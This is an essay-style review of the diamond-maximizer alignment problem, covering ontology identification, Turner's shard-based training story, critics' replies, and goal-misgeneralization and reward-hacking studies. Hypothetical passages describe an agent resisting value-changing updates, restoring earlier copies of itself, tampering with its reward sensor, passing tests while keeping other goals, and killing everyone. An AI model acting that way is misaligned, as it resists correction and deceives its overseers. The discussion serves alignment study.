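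The same behavior fits both accounts, and people's original values were never written down, so it is hard to tell whether a person's goal has survived a change or a similar one has replaced it. People are therefore a less informative example than they first appear. With a diamond maximizer, the programmers could compare the agent's behavior with the formula they had written.

### A universe of mere atoms

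Yudkowsky had also used people as evidence, but for the opposite purpose. His account of ontology identification quotes Democritus, the ancient Greek philosopher who held that sweetness, bitterness and color exist only by convention and that only atoms and the void are real. Some people who come to believe this feel anguish, because they think such a universe cannot contain love, free will or even persons.

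Yudkowsky suggests that people's desires evolved together with particular ways of representing the world. For example, people understand others through empathy, and their concern for others depends on representing them that way. When they imagine a person as a cloud of atoms, they don't feel that concern. They conclude that no arrangement of atoms could matter, and then learn that everything is an arrangement of atoms. AIXI-atomic went wrong in a similar way when its utility function assigned no value to diamonds made of protons and neutrons.

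People are weaker evidence that a mind can avoid this problem if they have it too. But most people go on loving their dogs after learning that dogs are made of cells. A commenter who shared Turner's view explained this by saying that people never have just one ontology. They learn many overlapping ways of thinking about the same things, and their values have adapted to several of these before they hear about cells. Afterward, they seldom think of a friend as a pile of cells, because doing so is rarely useful.

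Another commenter agreed that a new description usually leaves the old ones in place, but noted that some people go through something like an ontological crisis. Those who recover often find a more basic goal behind the one they lost. This account matches common experience better than the idea that every change of ontology threatens a person's values, and it explains why the anguish usually passes.

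Unlike AIXI-atomic, a person who studies chemistry adds atoms to a model of the world that still contains dogs and diamonds, and she can move between the two levels. Arbital had called for a formal theory of models with several levels, and human brains suggest that such models are possible and that values can attach to their upper levels. How people keep those values attached when the lower levels change is still unexplained. In the comments on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner wrote that the machinery was "presently magic to me."

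## Training an agent to value diamonds

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) describes a detailed scenario in which ordinary machine-learning methods produce an AI that makes a great many diamonds. The programmers reward the AI in situations involving diamonds early in training and rely on learning to connect the reward to a diamond concept the AI already has. They never write a utility function or search the AI's world model for that concept.

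Turner aims for an agent that makes lots of diamonds but may want other things too, unlike the agent in the thought experiment. He considers it "extremely hard and anti-natural" to get an agent to settle on maximizing a single simple quantity. He admits that he made up many details, and he thought language models were more likely to lead to general intelligence than the robot he describes. The AI kills everyone in the story, which Turner allows because he is only testing whether it ends up with the goal its trainers chose.

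### Forming a first motive

The story depends on shards, which are learned motives triggered by context, such as a craving for pretzels that a person feels only when a bag is nearby.

Training begins with a large network that learns to predict many kinds of data, including more data about diamonds than usual. Turner expects the network to form a concept of diamond at this stage, if diamond is the kind of concept different minds share. The network then learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk toward diamonds because they want them.

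Only then do the trainers introduce rewards. They place a diamond near the robot and reward it for approaching. The learning method, called policy gradient, makes actions that led to reward more likely and actions that led to a penalty less likely. In its simplest form, it changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = η · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here R is the reward that followed action a in situation s, π(a | s) is the probability the network gave that action, and η is a small step size. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in θ that raises the probability fastest. The formula contains the action and the reward but not the reason for the action. "Approach diamonds," "approach gems" and "approach shiny things" all lead the robot to the same stone, so a reward can strengthen any of them.

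Turner's remedy is to replace the diamond with other objects and penalize the robot for approaching them.

| In front of the robot | Result of approaching | Rule it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | reward | none |
| Sapphire | penalty | approach gems |
| Five chairs | penalty | approach objects |
| Shiny white object | penalty | approach shiny things |
| Small object | penalty | approach small things |

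The shiny white object could be a moissanite, the imitation that most needs testing. Turner also suggests finding which internal features a diamond activates, then adjusting the scenes until only the diamond feature separates the rewarded cases from the penalized ones.

He wants these trials, perhaps 50 to 1,000 of them, to take place before the agent knows anything about its training. An agent that understood the test could avoid the sapphire just to pass, while still wanting sapphires.

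The trainers don't need an exact definition of diamond. The shard responds more strongly to things closer to the agent's concept of diamond, so Turner expects the agent to seek typical diamonds. It would have little reason to make BC8 or carbon-14 crystals.

### Keeping the motive

The trainers then set harder tasks, such as chess games and mazes, and end each one with a diamond and a reward. Each task also strengthens motives specific to that task, but a diamond is present every time, so Turner expects the diamond shard to grow most. He also expects the agent to keep its concept of diamond as it learns more. As long as that concept leads the agent to rewards, the updates keep strengthening it, and a more alien concept is unlikely to replace it.

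To make the agent care about quantity, the trainers offer it lotteries. They penalize it for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50 percent chance of five, which averages 2.5 diamonds. Training on this lottery alone doesn't ensure that the agent values diamonds in proportion to their number. An agent that valued n diamonds at n² would also gamble, because 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 is more than 4.

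Eventually the agent understands its own training. If it predicts that an update would weaken its interest in diamonds, it also predicts fewer diamonds, so it tries to prevent the update. Turner imagines it testing updates on copies of itself and restoring an earlier version if its values drift.

The shards finally merge into a stable utility function. Suppose the agent keeps stopping to look at nearby diamonds and so misses a chance to acquire 100 distant ones. Collecting the distant ones first and then looking at the nearby ones would satisfy both motives better, so the agent rewrites itself to do that. The finished agent also has motives concerning power, reward, games and human approval, but its motives concerning diamonds dominate.

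Ontology identification comes up again in Turner's list of open questions. An agent that has always thought of itself as a robot may discover that it is a program running on a server farm. Turner leaves open what "near a diamond" would mean to a program spread across many machines. The agent would face this question at about the time it began to protect its values from change.

### Soares's reply

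Soares argued in an October 2022 reply that training that was only about diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that walks toward them. To make it intelligent, the trainers would need tasks that require thought, and rewards for those tasks would strengthen motives such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

Turner answered that his chess games and mazes already require thought and always end at a diamond. He agreed that other motives would form. His answer addresses the worry that the agent would never learn to think, but not how much the other motives would matter.

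Soares also expected the diamond motive itself to go wrong. The agent might come to want glittering things, stones cut in particular styles, or nearness to diamonds. Turner asked why these motives would replace the one for diamonds instead of existing alongside it. But he agreed that the agent not forming the right shard was a primary way his story could fail, and he thought fairly simple measures would plausibly prevent this.

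The objects in the table help keep the robot from learning to value glitter, but they don't keep it from learning to value being near diamonds, because it earns its first rewards by going up to diamonds and never by making one. Wentworth raised this problem in a comment on Turner's essay, adding that such an agent might dislike diamonds that were far away. He suggested rewarding it for the total amount of diamond in its surroundings. Turner agreed that the trainers could add diamond-making to the tasks, but he expected the agent to start making diamonds anyway. He gave the example that he liked the idea of building swarms of solar collectors around stars, though nobody had ever rewarded him for that. Adding the tasks still seems wiser, since it would take little extra work and the agent's whole purpose is to make diamonds.

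The disagreement about reflection is harder to settle. Soares argued that an agent's strongest motive may not survive once the agent thinks about its conflicting motives. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease, yet decide on reflection that the unease was right. Turner replied that an agent choosing mainly by the number of diamonds would not adopt a utility function that would lead to none. He granted that a shard must also be active while the agent is reflecting, and he expected compatible motives to divide resources between them. For example, the agent might use one kind of comet to make diamonds and another to make staples.

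A commenter thought that motives closely tied to planning, such as seeking power, would have an advantage, because the agent would use its planning machinery to reflect. Turner's reply works if the diamond shard is accurate and dominant when reflection begins, but that depends on the earlier training. If the wrong shard has formed, the reply doesn't hold.

Soares's last objection was that making a decent amount of diamond is a different problem from maximizing it. The original problem was meant to help researchers learn how to aim an idealized mind at a target. Turner said he had never claimed to solve that problem, and that MIRI should not have chosen it. The two agree that even if Turner's training fully succeeded, it would not solve the original problem for an unbounded agent.

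### When the trainers reward a fake

Wentworth thought the plan would fail because of imperfect labels. If the trainers sometimes reward the robot for approaching a convincing fake, they favor a shard for "things that look like diamonds," just as the mislabeled stones in the earlier example favored the button rule.

Turner and Pope doubted that a network would work out how its trainers assign rewards. People didn't discover the reward circuits in their own brains just by experiencing rewards, and had to learn about them from neuroscience. Turner added that the agent would already have a concept of diamond at this stage but would know nothing about the labeling.

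Wentworth answered that the agent doesn't need to understand the whole labeling process, because it can exploit any simple pattern in the trainers' mistakes. "Looks like a diamond" is a simple concept, and a useful one, since people wear diamonds and good fakes in the same kinds of jewelry. The intended motive is also less simple than it seems, because "approach a diamond" and "produce a diamond" combine different sets of concepts.

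Turner and Wentworth also disagreed about how much a few mistakes would matter. Suppose the trainers give 1,000 rewards, 20 of them for fakes. If a shard's strength is proportional to the number of rewards it fits, the look-alike shard and the diamond shard have strengths in the ratio 1,000 to 980. Wentworth suggested that strength would grow exponentially. If every reward a shard fits doubles its strength, the look-alike shard ends up 2²⁰, or about a million, times as strong. Turner expected something closer to proportional growth, though neither he nor Wentworth offered measurements. Wentworth later said that his objection didn't depend on exponential growth.

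If the agent's motives to make diamonds and to make fakes were nearly equal in strength, it might divide its resources between the two. Turner could count that as a success, since the agent would still make a huge number of diamonds. Wentworth was less hopeful about a mixture of imperfect motives, because a situation that makes one of them fail will probably make many of the others fail too.

A better sensor would lead to fewer mistakes. Another writer's essay draws on how animals find food. Tongues and noses detect sugar and fat chemically, and people have found it much harder to make convincing substitutes for these than to make convincing pictures. Trainers could build a similar sensor for diamond and let the agent form its concept around it, so that a picture of a diamond on a screen would earn no reward.

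The writer notices that the agent could lick the same diamond forever. Animals can't do this with food because they eat it. A diamond maximizer should let its diamonds accumulate, but the essay doesn't design a reward for that. A capable agent could also tamper with the sensor, though the writer, like Turner, hopes that by then it will have acquired values that make it refuse.

### Experiments on what agents learn to pursue

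Researchers can test the early steps of Turner's story on small agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an older experiment in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

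In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied how many exceptions an agent needs to see before it learns the right goal. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, but in some training mazes it was elsewhere. They then tested the mouse on 256 mazes with the cheese outside the corner. With standard training, the mouse kept favoring the corner until these exceptions made up about 10 percent of the training mazes. In another version, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and exceptions in about 1 percent of the training mazes were enough to stop the mouse from following the dish.

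Rare exceptions may have no effect on training. Suppose the score in each maze ranges from 0 to 1, and the cheese is outside the corner in a fraction α of the mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of those mazes, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If training stops when the average is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with a mouse that ignores the cheese.

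Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training on regret, which is the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the agent's own score:

G(π, m) = max(π′) V(π′, m) − V(π, m)

Here V(π, m) is the expected score of an agent that follows policy π in maze m, and π′ ranges over all policies. A second program searches for mazes with high regret and trains the agent on more of them. For a mouse that always goes to the corner, the high-regret mazes are those with the cheese somewhere else.

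In the corner mazes, all the regret-based methods worked when α was 1 percent. The strongest combination of methods did well in all three test environments, even when α was 1 in 100,000. But that combination calculated the best possible score exactly, which is rarely feasible outside a toy world. In the third environment, a game with keys and chests, one method that had to estimate this score did worse than standard training.

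These results support Turner's use of sapphires and chairs, provided the trainers show them often enough. But α is zero for an imitation that nobody has thought of, and a search for high regret can't find it unless the program can generate it. The method also assumes that the rewards are correct in the exceptional cases, an assumption Wentworth rejected. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes training on a family of imperfect objectives and evaluating the system on others held out of training. Turner's trainers could similarly keep moissanite out of the training scenes, then test whether the robot approaches it.

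Turner's story also depends on an early motive lasting. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape in mazes. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and the other 96 had a second stage that could have a different goal. Brown and Young then gave each agent a choice between two objects, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs.

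The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young assigned each object a score and used the scores to predict which object in a pair an agent would choose more often. They were right for about 90 percent of the pairs they had held back. Shape generally mattered more than color. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even if the second goal didn't include them.

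Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the weights of its features. Training raises the weights of the goal's features until the goal's value reaches a fixed level, which can be set at 1. The table shows the result if all weights start at 0 and all features are equally easy to learn.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
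| Red ring only | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In the last row, the red ring already has a value of 1/2 when the second stage begins, so training adds only 1/4 to each of its features. If the agent then chooses between a black cross and a black ring, it prefers the cross, although its latest training was on rings. This resembles Turner's claim that an established motive leaves less room for new ones. But if the agent first formed a motive for glitter, the same effect would help that motive survive.

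Brown and Young used one small network design and trained each agent only once. A version of their model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' preferences almost as well as the full version, so the order accounted for only a small part of the variation. A commenter on Turner's essay had doubted that early motives would matter much in very large networks, where each update makes a smaller change, and agents with 4.8 million parameters are too small to settle that question.

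The maze agents also lacked the pretraining that is supposed to give Turner's agent its concept of diamond. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies pretrained language models in simple grid worlds where the reward differs from the intended goal. It concludes that exploiting this difference results from optimizing an imperfect reward with a capable model, not from particular training choices. A model may therefore understand the intended goal from pretraining and still learn to pursue the reward.

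## What follows from diamonds for human values

Few alignment researchers care how much diamond the universe contains. They use the example to argue about goals that people do care about, and the argument has four premises:

1. Diamond is a simpler goal than human values.
2. Giving the agent unlimited computing power only removes difficulties.
3. A method for specifying human values would also work for diamond.
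4. Nobody knows how to specify diamond.

In this argument, specifying a goal means writing a rule that scores every outcome correctly, whatever form the agent's world model takes. Yudkowsky concludes that complex values can't be the whole reason alignment is hard. He also writes that if we can't solve ontology identification for diamonds, we probably can't solve it for much more complicated goals.

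### A modest conclusion and a strong one

Yudkowsky's main conclusion is only that complexity is not the sole obstacle to specifying a goal. If diamond is simple and the agent has as much computation as it can use, something else must be stopping people from writing the rule. The conclusion applies to human values if they face the same obstacle, and they seem to. A wish for one's friends to be happy, like the goal of making diamond, refers to things that an agent would have to find in its model.

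The last two premises alone imply that nobody can yet specify human values. If any method for specifying human values would also work for diamond, and nobody has a method for diamond, then nobody has one for human values.

A much stronger conclusion is that alignment can't be achieved until somebody solves the diamond problem. This requires the third premise to hold for every possible approach to alignment, including those nobody has thought of. It also requires a fifth premise, that an AI system can be safe only if its designers have specified its goal in this demanding sense. The simplicity of diamond matters here only as a reason to believe a method that works for human values would also work for diamond. Arbital doesn't draw the stronger conclusion, since it lists ontology identification among the problems that designers may be able to avoid in practice.

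### Whether diamond is the simpler goal

An older essay by Yudkowsky, which Matthew Barnett discusses in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), illustrates what complexity means here. A daughter whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her mother to be farther from its center, and a genie grants the wish by throwing the mother out. The daughter also wanted her mother alive and unburned, but each condition she adds leaves out others. Yudkowsky thinks that a finite message could describe all of a person's judgments, but not a short one, whereas the four-bond rule for diamond fits on one line.

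Turner considers diamond's crisp definition a red herring, since the agent in his training story pursues whatever fits its own concept of diamond. If real systems acquire goals this way, the length of a goal's definition is a poor guide to how hard the goal is to instill. Christiano's doubt that the diamond problem is much easier than the real one supports a similar conclusion. The questions about BC8 and carbon-13 show that even the concept of diamond involves a few value judgments.

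These objections barely weaken the modest conclusion. If the problem is almost as hard when the goal is diamond instead of human values, then the complexity of human values contributes little to the difficulty, which is what Yudkowsky wanted to show.

A goal that is short to write down can still be hard to give to an agent, and maximizing diamond might be harder to instill than human values. Turner thinks it is unnatural for a trained agent to settle on maximizing one simple quantity, while a mind with many moderate motives is at least possible, since people have such minds. If diamond is the harder goal, failing to build a diamond maximizer would be weak evidence that nobody can build a system that wants roughly what people want.

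### Whether computing power only removes difficulties

A designer with an unlimited computer can leave most of it idle, so any design that works on an ordinary machine would also run on the unlimited one. It therefore seems that the extra power can't hurt.

AIXI uses its unlimited computing power to consider arbitrary programs as hypotheses, which is why the programmer can't find diamond in them. A learner with limited resources has to compress what it knows into a form it can use quickly, and that form may contain concepts a person could recognize.

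Suppose two programs predict the camera data equally well. One is 1,000 bits long but needs 10¹²⁰ steps, because it calculates the motion of every particle since the universe began. The other is a million bits long but needs only 10¹² steps, because it stores summaries such as the location and size of each diamond. AIXI's prior gives the first program 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ times more weight, but a realistic learner can't run it, so it has to use the second.

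The example assumes that the efficient program's summaries resemble human concepts. Christiano and his co-authors worried about a messy model whose summaries don't, and a learner with limited computation also has more reason to reorganize its model as it learns. Limits on computation make readable concepts more likely but don't guarantee them. A designer with an unlimited computer could also impose such limits by considering only fast programs. So the premise is true of what designers could do with more computing power, but false of AIXI in particular. AIXI's failure by itself doesn't show that a more ordinary learner would fail.

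More computing power also makes mistakes in a goal more harmful, because a stronger search finds more of them. Suppose a rule for scoring plans by how much diamond they produce is nearly perfect but gives an enormous score to one worthless plan in every million. An agent that compares 1,000 plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding such a plan, while one that compares a billion will find about a thousand and carry one out. The unlimited agent therefore needs a far more accurate rule than a weak agent does.

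Whether this makes the thought experiment unfair depends on which systems it is meant to inform us about. Someone worried about AI far more capable than people has reason to demand a rule that still works under a very strong search. That demand is excessive for a system that chooses among a few dozen plans after a person has read each one.

### Whether a method for human values would cover diamond

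A fully general method would take a description of what someone wants and return a utility function, so one could apply it to a person who wanted only diamond. Alternatively, people who had built a highly capable AI that reliably served them could ask it to work out how to specify diamond. The premise is then true, but for a reason that doesn't support the strong conclusion, because the diamond problem would be solved after alignment instead of before it.

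The premise is most doubtful for methods that rely on human correction. People can keep telling an AI system when it has misunderstood them, and they have considerable authority over what they value. They can also see some of the results for most of what they care about. Such a method might produce a helpful assistant that never fully understands people's values, but it could not produce a diamond maximizer, which has to turn distant galaxies into diamond with nobody there to check the work.

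A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let D mean that somebody finds a method for diamond in the next decade, and H that somebody finds one for human values. Then

P(H) ≤ P(D) + P(H and not D)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a method that works for diamond. If every method that works for human values also works for diamond, she can assign at most a 5 percent chance to a method that works for human values. If she thinks there is also a 20 percent chance of a method that works for human values but not for diamond, the limit rises to 25 percent, and she can infer little about alignment from her pessimism about diamond.

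MIRI's researchers have doubted that correction would be enough. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains their objection to the research program of CHAI, Stuart Russell's alignment group at the University of California, Berkeley. In its opening joke, people have programmed an AI to optimize their preferences instead of its own. The AI announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color, and it is uncertain only about which color that is. If every goal it considers involves paperclips, people's answers can change only the color.

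An Arbital article that Barnett quotes describes the ideal as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns what people value. The function might be much shorter than a list of those values, because it could refer to people and leave the AI to learn the rest from evidence. According to the article, every formal proposal for such a function as of 2017 had failed almost at once.

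This approach, which alignment researchers call indirection, provides some of the best support for the modest conclusion. Soares thinks indirection is probably the right way to deal with complex values. If he is right, programmers don't have to write down what people want, but their function still has to find the people in a physical description of the universe. This is the ontology identification problem with people in place of diamonds. People are probably harder to identify correctly, because it matters a great deal whether the function includes chimpanzees, simulated people or a person who has been manipulated.

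### Language models that know what diamond is

Barnett's post is about human values, but it also bears on the claim that nobody can specify diamond. He argued that MIRI's researchers used to expect two difficulties: specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and getting an AI to maximize it. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could already give reasonable answers to moral questions and usually did what its users meant. Barnett took this as evidence that the first difficulty was smaller than MIRI had thought.

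He distinguished this from the claim that GPT-4 understands human values. A system might understand them but lie or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gave answers that people could read and use. He expected later models that handle images as well as text to serve as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as a person. He didn't claim that GPT-4 wanted to maximize human value, or that getting a system to do so would be easy.

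The order of events matters to his case because if AI had learned to understand language only just before it became dangerous, nobody would have had time to use that understanding in alignment. Yudkowsky seemed to expect roughly this. When someone wrote in 2010 that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." A colleague at MIRI later acknowledged that neither of them had predicted such capable language models so early.

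In the comments under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting human judgments. He argued that the complexity of a wish matters because someone has to get all of it into the AI's preferences, and having it in the AI's predictions is not enough. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which are necessary but were never the main obstacle to building one.

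Soares suggested that Barnett's argument might be that language models showed human values are easy to extract from data about people, and so are more like "diamond" than like random noise. Barnett said this restatement was the closest to what he meant. But Soares thought most of the difficulty was in aiming an AI at any chosen target, which he recalled guessing was at least 80 percent of the problem. He gave diamond as the standard example of a target.

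Both sides can therefore accept the modest conclusion. If Barnett is right that language models have largely solved the problem of complexity, and if aiming an AI at a goal is still unsolved, then complexity was never the only obstacle. The two sides disagree about how much progress the models represent and about what MIRI used to believe.

### From knowing to wanting

One explanation for why an AI system can have accurate knowledge but the wrong goals is that prediction errors reveal false beliefs but not unwanted goals. If a system misunderstands chemistry, its predictions will fail and training will correct them. A system that aims to make moissanite instead of diamond can still predict the behavior of both accurately.

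Another commenter argued that a better world model makes every goal easier to refer to, including the wrong ones. Let K(g) be the number of bits needed to pick out goal g, given everything the model already represents. If training favors simple goals as AIXI's prior favors short programs, and two goals fit the training data equally well, their odds are

P(diamond) / P(looks like diamond) = 2^(K(looks like diamond) − K(diamond))

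Suppose a crude model needs 500 bits to specify "diamond" and 490 to specify "looks like diamond", while a much better model needs 20 and 10. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against diamond in both models, even though both goals are far easier to specify in the better one. The bit counts are invented, and real training may not follow this rule, but the example shows why a system's excellent grasp of diamond isn't enough to predict which goal it will have. Experiments on trained agents give more direct evidence.

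Some readers thought the distinction between knowing and wanting was less clear than this in practice. One pointed out that when developers train a language model on human ratings, the reward model that scores its answers starts out as a copy of a pretrained language model. The network that supplies the goal should therefore know whatever the pretrained model knows. Another asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. A third granted that current models do care about people's preferences, but thought the hard part was making a powerful AI do so robustly. This reader would be more optimistic about a model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters.

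### Using a language model as the rule

The reply that knowing differs from wanting doesn't apply to the unreflective diamond maximizer, whose programmers write its utility function themselves. They could try to define the goal as

U(outcome) = the language model's answer to "How much diamond is there?"

This is very short. One summary of Barnett's position, which he called reasonably accurate, similarly described a piece of code that calls GPT and asks it what is good. A critic replied that code for dialing a random phone number and asking whoever answers is just as short, and that nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model built into an AI system could share the system's knowledge and follow its reasoning as it happens.

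For diamond, the first problem is the input to the utility function. A language model takes text or images, but AIXI's outcomes are states of arbitrary programs. Describing those states in words would require a translator, which is the honest reporter that Christiano and his colleagues were looking for. If the translator supplied only predicted camera images, the agent would again hang a photograph in front of its lens.

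An agent that thinks in language might avoid the translation. One commenter suggested using text as a bottleneck, so that a system has to think in words people can read. Yudkowsky also counted the prominence of language models as a small reason for hope, because English sentences might become essential to an AI's thinking, though he considered the opacity of the neural networks a much larger reason for pessimism. The word "diamond" would already be part of the model in which such an agent plans, which is far more than AIXI's programmer had. But a plan described in words could still leave out the silicon in a crystal of moissanite, and the agent would have a reason to prefer such descriptions.

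The rule also has to stay accurate under a search for its mistakes. A model that answers ordinary questions about gemstones as well as a mineralogist could still give absurd answers about arrangements of matter that no mineralogist has seen. Soares raised the same concern about human values, predicting that a powerful AI optimizing for GPT-4's concept of morality would not produce a good future, even if its designers could make it pursue exactly that concept.

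Whether anyone can specify diamond depends on what "specify" means. People have built systems that can explain what diamond is and identify it from a good description, but nobody has written a rule that a maximizer could apply to any world model without finding a serious error. A similar ambiguity appeared in the argument about MIRI's example of a magic broom that floods a room while filling a cauldron. A critic said that GPT-4's ability to follow everyday instructions should count heavily against the example. A commenter who had worked on the example with Yudkowsky and Soares answered that they had wanted a formal description of an optimizer that fills the cauldron and stops, not a practical way to fill one. This answer is consistent with the purpose of the diamond problem, but it also means that the lack of a formal description doesn't show that practical methods will fail.

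Part of the disagreement may also come from the phrase "human values". One reader thought Barnett meant what people say when asked, while MIRI meant what they would conclude after idealized reflection. A language model can report the first fairly well, but it is much harder to check whether it knows the second. The two differ less for diamond, since hardly anyone expects long reflection to change which stones we consider diamonds. Some researchers also expect an AI's concepts to match ours best for things like electrons and less well for anything involving actions or the AI itself. If so, diamond is among the easiest targets for a language model. Success with diamond would remove one argument for pessimism, but it wouldn't show how to specify human values, because the third premise lets us infer success with diamond from success with human values, but not the reverse.

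### Later positions

A later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, takes a position between the two sides. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, especially on pictures designed to fool them, yet they can be reliable enough for practical use even on unfamiliar images. The essay suggests that AI systems with somewhat alien motives might likewise be safe enough, and is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares. But it warns that relying on such motives in systems smarter than people is extremely dangerous, and recommends moving quickly to some other arrangement. This weakens the strong conclusion, since it allows for safety without a perfect match between concepts. It helps less with a diamond maximizer, which would search for the cases where its concept differs from ours.

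The survey *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) still puts "Value is fragile and hard to specify" first among the problems recognized by what it calls the orthodox view, and connects it with 24 research agendas. It explains that values are complex and depend on context, which is the part of the difficulty that the diamond example was meant to exclude. The number of agendas measures how much attention the problem gets, and a problem can get a lot of attention even after language models have made it easier.

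*The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes*, a post from August 2026, separates the issues in a way that fits the diamond argument better. It treats finding out what people intend as one open problem, and puts whether a goal survives when an AI rebuilds its world model under a separate heading. Its table of published work contains little evidence on the second question. The post, written with help from language models, warns that a gap in the table could mean neglect, a problem that no longer matters, or a mistake in the classification. The table is therefore only weak evidence that the problem is still open, and it gives no reason to think that alignment depends on solving it.

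Barnett had asked his critics to name something people can do in specifying values that language models would not soon be able to do. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. He didn't expect it to come up with indirection by itself. A comparable test for diamond would train a model only on text from before the discovery of the atomic nucleus. Researchers could make the model's concept of diamond the goal of a simple planner, teach the model nuclear physics, and see whether the planner still chose the same stones.
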